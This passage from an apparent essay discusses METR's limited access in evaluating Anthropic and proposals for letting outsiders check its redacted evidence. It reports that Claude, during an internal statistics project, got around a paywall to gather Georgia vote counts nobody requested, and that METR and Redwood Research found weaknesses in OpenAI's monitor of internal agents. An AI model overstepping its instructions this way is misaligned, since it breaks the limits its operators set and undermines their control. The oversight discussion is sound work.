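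METR's access also had limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. It acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have provided access and free use of their models. None of this shows that METR's judgement was biased, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR, which depends on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates.

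Agents used inside companies have exceeded their instructions, so outsiders have good reason to want more than a company's own assurances. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

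Some evidence could reach outsiders without reaching competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that the United States Congress should obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the data. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic hash of the redacted evidence now and release the evidence itself in a year or two, when it would be less useful to rivals. Others could then check whether METR had judged well, but too late to inform decisions about the models Anthropic builds in the meantime. Faster research would increase the number of those models.
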